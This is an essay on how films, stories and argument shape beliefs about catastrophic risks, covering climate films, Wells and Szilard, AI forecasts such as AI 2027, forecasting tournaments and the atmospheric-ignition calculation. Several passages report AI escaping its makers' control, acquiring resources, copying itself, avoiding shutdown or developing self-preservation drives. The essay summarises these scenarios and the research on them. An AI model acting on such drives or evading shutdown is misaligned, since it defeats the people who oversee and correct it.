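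*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is about a danger that audiences knew less well. Global warming shuts down an ocean current, and within days much of the northern hemisphere freezes. The real current could weaken or collapse, but far more slowly. In an American survey that Anthony Leiserowitz published later that year, about half of those who had seen the film said it had made them more worried about global warming. Viewers also thought various disasters were more likely, and gave climate policy a higher priority, than people who hadn't seen it. Leiserowitz adjusted for differences such as political views, but people already worried about the climate may still have been more likely to see the film.

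Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006), in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?*, questioned British cinema-goers before and after the film. Afterwards, they were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, but thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events. Many had trouble telling the science from the fiction. Perhaps the instant ice age seemed so absurd that they also doubted the milder disasters scientists had warned about. Worry rose in both this study and Leiserowitz's, but Leiserowitz found the opposite effect on probability. The difference may come from the two countries, the questions or the way each study compared people.

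That worry may not last. Rachel Howell (2011) followed people who had seen *The Age of Stupid*, a climate film in which an archivist in the ruined world of 2055 watches documentary footage from our time. Viewers were more concerned and more motivated to act straight after the film, but these effects had gone when Howell asked again 10 to 14 weeks later.

*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, is the best-known study of how fiction changes beliefs about weapons that didn't yet exist in the form people feared. It reports a survey experiment about "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Americans who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. But this was only a correlation, and people who dislike the idea of armed robots might remember those films better.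 In the experimental part, some people were reminded of science fiction before they answered. The result was less simple, and the paper's subtitle begins "Yes and No".

All these films and surveys concerned dangers that most people already thought possible in some form. Nobody seems to have tested whether a film can persuade people that something they thought physically impossible is possible, although Nielsen suspects stories have done this to many of those who say yes to the oracle.

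### What Szilard took from H. G. Wells

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) seems to have prepared the physicist Leo Szilard to recognize a real danger. It describes scientists learning to release the energy of the atom in 1933, and a war in the 1950s in which "atomic bombs" destroy the world's great cities. Szilard read it in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

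Leo Szilard later said that H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* made a great impression on him, but that he regarded it as only fiction and it did not set him wondering whether such things could happen. The novel mattered more once he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, saying he understood what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". In 1934 he also sent some pages of the novel to the industrialist Hugo Hirst, remarking that writers might forecast the industrial uses of the new physics better than scientists.

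Wells's novel gave Szilard a picture of what atomic bombs could do, but not the physics. The bombs in it go on exploding for years, and Wells wrote it before anyone had discovered the neutron, the particle that Szilard's chain reaction needed. Reading it may have made Szilard act sooner and more cautiously than he would have otherwise. A colleague who had the same idea but hadn't read Wells might have published it.

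Wells's atomic bombs do not show that frightening novels tend to come true. He also wrote about a man who makes himself invisible, a material that blocks gravity, a food that produces giants and an invasion from Mars. People remember the atomic bombs because somebody later built real ones. Clarke's collection of mistaken experts has the same selection problem, except that here the remembered cases make the novelists look good.

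The science behind the novel gave people in 1914 a better reason for alarm than the story did. Wells took it from *The Interpretation of Radium*, a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and dedicated the novel to that book. Radium gives off heat for years without burning, so its atoms must contain an enormous store of energy. In 1904 Soddy had told an audience of military engineers that whoever learned to control that energy would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. He overestimated how much it could destroy, but he based his warning on measurements, and Wells's plot added no further evidence.

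A story or a warning may also help to bring about what it describes. Nielsen compares recipes for ruin to folk-tale demons that appear when someone speaks their true name, and thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several people to start what became the leading AI companies. Szilard recalled that Wells's novel didn't have that effect on him, but people don't always know where their ideas come from, as the experiments with false facts showed.

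### Which catastrophes get a story

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a *good-story bias*. If people judge what is realistic partly by what they have seen on screen, they will overestimate dangers that make good stories and neglect others. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Such an ending may be more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would not be fun to watch.

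A recipe for ruin makes a good story because it offers a lone genius, a secret and a race against time. But in most films somebody catches the villain just in time, because the story would have no final act if the device simply worked. Someone raised on such films might too easily believe both that a recipe exists and that somebody would stop it in time. These two errors could partly cancel out in a guess about the overall danger, but not in an answer to the oracle, which concerns only whether the recipe exists.

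Correcting for good-story bias could lower the estimated total risk of extinction as easily as raise it. Bostrom proposed giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to exciting ones, and he thought this might raise the total. But films also neglect the most boring possibility, that civilization carries on much as before, and giving that more credence would lower the total.

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized a related habit in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he talked about advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were past cases to learn from. A screenwriter chooses the events in a film, so they are no guide to how often such things happen in reality. Even a careful novelist has to pick one course of events, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Yudkowsky also thought that people who know all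 this still start from the film and usually adjust too little. He meant this to apply to comforting stories as much as to alarming ones.

An invented case can still suggest a possibility worth checking, though the evidence has to come from the check, not the story. Nielsen's magnesium planet is fiction too, but a chemist can check whether its sands would burn.

Ben Landau-Taylor thinks the demand for such stories matters more. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), he argues that since the First World War, Western publics have always feared that some technology was about to destroy civilization. Interwar politicians feared bombers, later generations feared fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming, and now many people fear AI. On his account, intellectuals first describe something that would be fatal if it went to an extreme, and then some of them vividly describe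 it happening within a decade or two. Journalists and novelists spread this description without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

He also mentions fears that never became popular, including engineered pandemics, self-replicating "grey goo" and accidents at particle accelerators. These are the closest to a recipe for ruin. He suggests that they fit less neatly into the idea of industrial civilization dying of its own hubris, and that the most competent activists chose other causes. If so, how much the public fears a danger depends a good deal on whether somebody found a good way to tell a story about it.

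This is a plausible account of how fears spread, but it can't show that a particular fear is unfounded. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits. Some of his judgements are open to dispute. For instance, he treats nuclear winter as largely discredited, although climate scientists were still publishing models in 2022 in which billions of people starve after a large nuclear war.

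### Dismissing a danger as science fiction

Fiction can also make a real danger easier to dismiss. When Szilard read about atomic bombs in 1932, he thought of them only as part of a novel. The British cinema-goers may have done something similar with extreme weather. In debates about AI, people often tell worried researchers that they have seen too many *Terminator* films. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, has complained about newspapers illustrating the subject with that film's robot, because it suggests a machine that hates people. Russell worries about a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

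If someone believes in a danger only because of a film, it is fair to criticize their reasons, but that doesn't show the danger isn't real. Science fiction writers have described moon landings and submarines as well as time machines, so the appearance of something in science fiction is very weak evidence either way about whether it is possible.

In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium bomb. The Manhattan Project's security officers feared a leak and sent agents to question the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell. There had been no leak, since the science came from work physicists had published before the war. The officers took the story seriously because they knew that such a bomb was possible. The bomb was more plausible than the magazine's other inventions, but an ordinary reader had little reason to think so.

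The students in Green and Brock's experiment were just as persuaded by a story when it was labelled as fiction, yet people dismiss a danger for resembling fiction. This may be because the students had no particular reason to argue with the story, while somebody who hears a claim about AI or a new weapon in a debate is already looking for objections and can use the memory of a silly film as one. This is a guess, because the experiments on reading don't cover that situation.

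### AI forecasts written as stories

Two widely read warnings about AI in 2025 used narrative on purpose. *AI 2027*, published in April by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, follows a fictional AI company through the next few years, mostly month by month. It has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people keep some control. In the other, the company races ahead and its AI eventually kills almost everyone.

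AI 2027 says that writing out a whole scenario made its writers notice questions and connections they had missed when thinking in general terms, and it compares this to military planners acting out a war over Taiwan. They also wanted people to read the story, and Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the material to make it more engaging. Vice President J. D. Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

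*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, followed in September. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control and eventually destroys humanity. The story helps readers picture one way this could happen, but isn't meant as a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the ending but not the route, and compare this to being confident of losing to a very strong chess program without knowing which moves it will make.

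Yudkowsky's use of fiction is consistent with his 2007 essay, which objected to treating stories as evidence, because he doesn't present this story as evidence. Readers may still treat it as evidence, since labels and warnings had little effect in the experiments. Nielsen also points out that authors struggle to write convincing characters much cleverer than themselves. Any plan that Sable follows is one that Yudkowsky and Soares could think of, so a reader who finds a flaw in it has found a mistake by two human beings and learned rather little about what a superintelligence could do.

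Critics have objected to both the forecasts and the storytelling. A physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model behind the dates in *AI 2027* and argued that there was little justification for the shape of its main curve, which led to superhuman programming within a few years almost regardless of the starting point. Alexander, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thought the Sable story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. If he is right, the story may have put off some of the readers it was meant to persuade.

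In Palladium, Landau-Taylor makes the broader complaint that writers of such scenarios jump from showing that a catastrophe is possible in principle to suggesting that it will happen soon. He accepts that the leading thinkers behind these warnings usually qualify their predictions, and gives *AI 2027* as an example. Some critics thought the title meant that its authors expected the apocalypse in 2027, so the authors added a note at the top. In it, they explain that they had thought 2027 the single most likely year for AI with human-level general abilities to arrive, but that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. They had included this in a footnote from the start.

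A detailed scenario is also less likely to come true than a vague one, though people can judge it more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. But unlike *The Terminator*, it gives critics claims they can check. Titotal could find fault with the curve because it had been published, and anyone can compare the scenario's dated claims with what has happened since.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of how either work affects its readers. Sales figures and a vice president's remark show that people read them, but not that anybody changed their mind, and many readers were probably already worried about AI. The meta-analyses suggest a small average effect, perhaps no bigger than a plain report with the same content would have. But most of those studies tested short health messages, and a whole book may affect readers differently.

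Researchers could test how the scenario affects beliefs by giving it to some people, a plain report of the same claims to others and nothing to a third group, then questioning everyone immediately and again some months later. They would need to ask separately about worry, probability and policy. They should also ask separately whether such a catastrophe is possible and whether it will come soon, since a reader might take only one of these ideas from the story.

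## Why argument rarely brings the two sides together

Stories seem to shift beliefs a little. Evidence and argument can shift them much more, as they have in physics. Nielsen recalls that as a teenager he thought time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, was obviously wrong, but he came to accept it because there were so many facts he couldn't explain without it. Physicists settled the matter remarkably fast and didn't split into believers and unbelievers. In discussions of the risk from artificial superintelligence, he sees people change their minds about small things but seldom about the risk itself. He first blamed the quality of the work. Now he thinks the problem is extremely hard, partly because three "persuasion paradoxes" hinder good arguments both for and against the danger.

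### The danger in a detailed proof

The most direct way to show that a catastrophe could happen is to describe, step by step, how somebody would cause it. But the more convincing the description, the more it helps anyone who wants to follow it. Nielsen's example is an antimatter bomb. Instructions that anybody could check and follow would be a far better argument than the remark that a superintelligence might think of some, but they would also let readers build the bomb. Even showing that antimatter is a little easier to make than people thought would help someone trying to build one. He compares this to a boss asking you to make the case for firing you, when it is in your interest to do it badly. When he heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad, he understood the frustration but thought the vagueness was worth preserving.

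Detailed evidence that a danger is real can also help someone cause it, and this paradox is sharpest with recipes for ruin. The most direct proof that one exists would be the recipe itself, which is by definition cheap and easy to follow. A detailed story about a rogue superintelligence is little use to a reader who doesn't have a superintelligence.

Even a hint about a recipe may reveal too much. Ted Taylor, the bomb designer, told John McPhee that there was a way to make a nuclear bomb "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee published Taylor's remarks in a book, and Nielsen reports that they prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because fissile material is still hard to get.

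A sceptic can fairly object that accepting danger as a reason to withhold details would excuse any vague claim. A crank with no evidence and an expert with a terrible secret would both decline to give details, and a listener couldn't tell them apart. So nobody should treat missing details as a sign of danger, but they aren't much of a sign of safety either. Nielsen notes in a footnote that "you have no concrete scenario" is a reasonable objection to many supposed risks, such as a meteor strike, because nobody has a reason to hide the scenario. Here people do have a reason, so the sceptic can't rely on that objection. That still gives the worried person no new argument, and someone who was doubtful to begin with can reasonably stay doubtful.

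The paradox justifies withholding instructions, but not refusing to say what kind of mechanism is involved, which step is the most doubtful, or what result would show that the worry was mistaken. Biologists shared this kind of information about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Some scientists think that immune defences would fail to recognize such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life joined others in explaining the danger in the journal *Science*, and publicly gave up the work. Other biologists could criticize their reasoning even though nobody had published a method. When even that much would be unsafe, a few trusted specialists could check a claim in private, though everybody else would then have to take their word for it.

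Sceptics also have a reason for secrecy, because if one of them publishes the flaw in a proposed recipe, the next person to attempt it will know what to fix.

### Warnings that change what they predict

Nielsen's second paradox is that a strong enough argument that a catastrophe is coming will probably make people act to prevent it. If somebody had published a convincing argument around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. His real example is climate change, where fear has helped drive investment in renewable energy. When he wrote in 2023, use of renewables was typically growing by about 15 per cent a year and use of fossil fuels by a few per cent at most.

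If a worried person persuades others to take precautions and no disaster follows, the warning may look like a false alarm. But survival after precautions doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, so it doesn't support the sceptics' view. A sceptic who persuaded everyone to relax might bring about the disaster he had ruled out.

This is the weakest of the three paradoxes, because people often don't act on a good argument. By Nielsen's own figures, fossil fuel use was still growing decades after scientists had agreed about the warming. A proof that some weapon is possible might also start a race to build it. Nielsen sees no contradiction in arguments that sometimes create a danger and sometimes avert one, since in both cases people act on what they have come to understand. The paradox hardly matters to the doomsday question, because precautions can stop somebody from using a recipe for ruin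 but can't change whether nature allows one. It helps explain why forecasts of ruin are hard to settle, but not why people answer the oracle's question in opposite ways.

### Plans that nobody can describe

The last paradox, Nielsen says, is that if people can describe a path to catastrophe in detail, the path doesn't require superhuman intelligence. When someone who warns about AI offers a detailed plan, sceptics will reply that people could already carry it out without AI. If the warning comes without a plan, they will object that there isn't one. But sceptics have the same problem, since nobody can show that a defence would stop plans that nobody can think of. Nielsen borrows the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's image of "an opaque wall across the future". The wall isn't completely opaque, because a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics and couldn't prove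 that 2 + 2 = 5.

Nielsen's version is too strong, since describing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anybody can describe reading every published paper about proteins and comparing a billion designs, but no human could do it. So a worried person can say something concrete about how a superintelligence might find a recipe without being able to find one themselves. And if somebody did find one unaided, they would have answered the oracle's question, even if this proved little about AI.

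### The tournament of 2022

Nielsen drew all this from conversations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has measured how much people change their minds when they argue about such dangers for months. It asked about human extinction and similar catastrophes, especially from AI, but did not ask the doomsday question. Its results are only a proxy for belief in recipes for ruin, because someone can expect AI to end humanity by slow and expensive means, or think a cheap recipe exists but no AI will find it.

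The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The other 80 were experts on subjects related to the risks. The organizers put people in teams, paid prizes for accuracy and rewarded persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good predictions.

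The experts and the superforecasters did not persuade each other much. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested an innocent explanation. Many participants had perhaps never heard the arguments about AI and extinction before, and even a clever person might not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

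### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They found the worried group, all experts on the subject, through the wider effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

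For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and in video calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
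| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Some of this small movement had nothing to do with the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They became less worried because others had started to worry, which is a small example of Nielsen's second paradox.

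Alexander's explanation now looks weaker, since the members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well and still weren't convinced. But 22 people is a small sample, and Rosenberg and colleagues picked them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. People in adversarial collaborations on other subjects seldom abandon their theories either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

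The groups were still far apart. A 20 per cent chance of catastrophe means odds of 1 to 4, while a 0.12 per cent chance means odds of about 1 to 830. To move from 0.12 per cent to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates a good deal and so might bring the two sides together. The answers were usually due by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would be more worried if the answer was yes, and the others would be less worried if it was no. But for a typical pair of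 opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The report includes an example of what a fairly strong crux does to one person. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the alarming answer will turn out to be true. If it does, she goes up to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, she goes down to 0.41. The two possibilities average out at her present view, as they should:

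0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

So the alarming answer multiplies her odds by about three and a half. She would need more than four separate answers with that much effect to close the gap between the two groups.

The groups also wanted to know different things. The questions that mattered most to the worried participants' views were mostly about whether researchers would learn to make AI do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about the development of lethal technologies and about AI systems harmfully seeking power. A clear answer to one group's main question would hardly matter to the other. The sceptics' questions about lethal technologies came closest to the subject of recipes for ruin. A related disagreement was over whether killing every human would stay difficult even for an advanced AI.

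Much of the gap came from assumptions that weren't about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid end to humanity is unlikely. The worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for predicting the future.

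These starting points determine where people place the burden of proof. People who start from a slowly changing world expect the worried to prove that this time is different, while those who start from the extinct mammals expect the sceptics to prove that humans would be safe. Neither proof is available, so each side can look at the same discussion and conclude that the other has failed to make its case.

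Part of the groups' apparent disagreement about whether disaster could happen was about when it might. When they considered the next thousand years and counted other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, their median estimates of the risk were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Many sceptics also regarded their own estimates as worryingly high, and one remarked that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

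Nielsen's camps may likewise be thinking of different periods, so asking them about dates might bring them closer than another hour of argument.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. By then they had changed the subtitle to refer to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls".

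### Accuracy so far

If one group were clearly better at forecasting, outsiders could believe that group. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Across three written tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the results that AI achieved, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that result an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

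This favours the experts, but less than four independent successes would, because all four results came from the same rapid progress in AI. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

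Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of both did no better than a rule that nothing will change or that current trends will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly is therefore a good one for most short-range questions. But such a rule always misses events like the discovery of a recipe for ruin, so success on those questions is little guide to whether one will be discovered. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks, so outsiders can't yet use the track records to decide whom to believe.

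### Ignorance or real disagreement

Many sceptics may not have studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of opinion. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people control and can always switch off, while others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first cluster knew less about AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources.

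Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also remained sceptical after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

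Field also had his participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then answer the same questions again. Three were warnings, including an extract by Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of argument. About one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to accept.

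The adversarial collaboration and Field's survey show that people can disagree for a long time, or still disagree after reading a short text, but they don't show exactly where the arguments diverge. In *Why They Disagree* (first posted December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for that point in interviews. They used language models to go through 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, break each guest's views about AI into conclusions and premises, and label every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. Then they paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and had the models find pairs of premises that couldn't both be true.

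More than 7,500 pairs contradicted each other. Causal beliefs made up 40 per cent of the underlying clashes and forecasts 26 per cent, both well above what their frequency in the arguments would predict. Facts made up 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the clashes, and values made up only 11 per cent of the clashes. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the risks are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

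Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said, not why they believed it, and podcast guests aren't a representative sample. Speakers often leave premises unstated, and the models had to fill in at least one for three quarters of the conclusions. Human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers. Still, the method can detect disputes about values, since these played a larger part when the guests discussed whether AI companions could replace human relationships, though that sample was too small to be sure. The result also agrees with what Rosenberg and colleagues learned when they brought opponents together for eight weeks. It would be encouraging if the same held for recipes for ruin, because research can in principle settle a question about causes.

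### Loyalty, money and standards of proof

Nielsen thinks it too glib to blame the disagreement mainly on self-interest, although each side accuses the other of wanting money, power or publicity. Many worried people have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and sceptics have more interest in staying alive than in getting rich. The tournament supports his view, because its superforecasters could win prizes for accuracy and were the more sceptical group. He does give incentives some weight, because he expects AI to bring large, visible benefits soon while the people who worry keep seeming wrong, which will make it pleasant and profitable to side with the optimists. These incentives may do more to explain which opinions spread than who first held them.

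Group loyalty is harder to rule out. Nielsen believes that someone with a strong first intuition about the risk is likely to change it only if their friends think differently, and he says people fall back on "vibe and tribe" because the arguments are weak. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants were using their peers as a source of information. If people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, something important must have happened. An observer would see the same behavior in either case, and either would keep the groups in disagreement, since each learns mainly from its own members.

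Nielsen's preferred explanation is that people have different thresholds for conviction. Some want direct proof of a catastrophe before they worry, while others are comfortable with simplified models and rough arguments. The sceptics in the collaboration fit the first group well, because theory seldom moved them and they said that real demonstrations would. A high standard of proof can explain why people stay near their starting points, but it doesn't explain why those starting points were already far apart.

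A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann suggests why those starting points matter so much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes the result. Rational people who start with the same probabilities can't keep disagreeing if they know one another's current estimates and know that everyone is rational. So when people keep disagreeing, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold. The participants in the collaboration knew one another's estimates and could explain one another's arguments, so they most likely began with different assumptions or didn't quite trust one another's reasoning.

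People respond to evidence when there is some, so stubbornness seems a poor explanation for the continuing disagreement. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which an AI answered believers in conspiracy theories with facts chosen for their particular beliefs, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. Conspiracy theories usually include specific claims that somebody can check, whereas the belief that a recipe for ruin exists, or that none does, includes hardly any.

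On this evidence, the two sides probably still disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions and use different standards of proof, which loyalty helps to keep in place. Some of the assumptions may come from people's professional backgrounds, and some people may avoid the argument altogether because they dislike thinking about mass death.

### Arrhenius and Ångström

Eminent scientists once disagreed about global warming for similar reasons. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. A few years later another Swede, the physicist Knut Ångström, reported an experiment that seemed to refute him. An assistant had passed infrared radiation, the kind the Earth gives off as it loses heat, through a tube of carbon dioxide. Removing a third of the gas barely changed how much radiation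 got through. Ångström concluded that the carbon dioxide already in the air was absorbing nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would do very little.

Nielsen describes the two men as believing different toy models, and neither model was foolish. A measurement supported Ångström's, and for decades most scientists thought he had won. But he mistakenly treated the atmosphere as if it were one tube of gas. The Earth's temperature depends largely on the thin upper layers, from which heat escapes into space, and extra carbon dioxide affects that escape even if the air below already absorbs all the heat it can. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, long after both men had died. More observations and better models led to the modern consensus in the 1980s and 1990s.

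Nielsen thinks the debate about superintelligence is still at the toy-model stage. He compares it to an earlier case in which the alarming answer proved correct. The comparison explains well how two able people can reason carefully and reach opposite conclusions, but it isn't evidence for either side of the current debate, because he could have found other cases in which the alarming answer proved wrong.

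He also thinks the present argument is harder, because climate scientists could improve a physical model and compare it with the real atmosphere, whereas a superintelligence might do something decisive that nobody can predict. The doomsday question is difficult for a similar reason. No model covers every possible mechanism, though physicists can still check a single proposed mechanism.

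## Three feared catastrophes that were checked

When somebody says exactly how a catastrophe would happen, specialists can test the idea. Physicists did so in the 1940s, when they calculated whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Chemists did so around 1970, after a physicist warned that a newly discovered kind of water might turn the oceans into more of itself. Since 2024 biologists have been arguing about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made.

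### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, during early planning for the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller's calculations suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the air and ignite the atmosphere, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He took this to Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who later headed the project's theoretical division, and Bethe soon decided that it couldn't happen. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, was more shaken. He later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

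Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. Nuclei repel one another, so fusion requires an extremely high temperature, but a nuclear bomb is also extremely hot. If fusion in one patch of air heated the next patch enough to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world like fire through a forest.

A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it, and the same is true here. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in LA-602, a report for the Los Alamos laboratory dated August 1946. The gain is the energy from fusing nitrogen. The main loss is radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes instead of keeping the air hot. The three physicists called the ratio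 of the two the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

The reaction dies out if the safety factor is above 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction, and that each reaction released a high figure of 17.7 million electron volts. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. But it bothered them that the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, thousands of times the temperature at the centre of the Sun.

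The real margin was larger than 1.6, because they had calculated that figure by assuming the worst about nitrogen. As a best estimate, 1.6 would be a thin margin with the whole world at stake. Assuming the worst also guarded against underestimating a reaction, the mistake the designers of Castle Bravo later made with lithium.

It would also be very hard to get the air that hot, because a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across. On the report's figures, this would take the energy from completely fissioning about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, and at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The first bomb, tested in New Mexico in July 1945, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. If a reaction did start, it would lose energy faster as it grew, because light crossing a larger fireball picks up more energy from the electrons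 and carries it away.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident on the report's last page, where they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They also thought a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactive fallout. Their argument was complicated and had little experimental support, so they called further work "highly desirable". Less than a year earlier, Teller had told Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, and that the danger lay in human behaviour.

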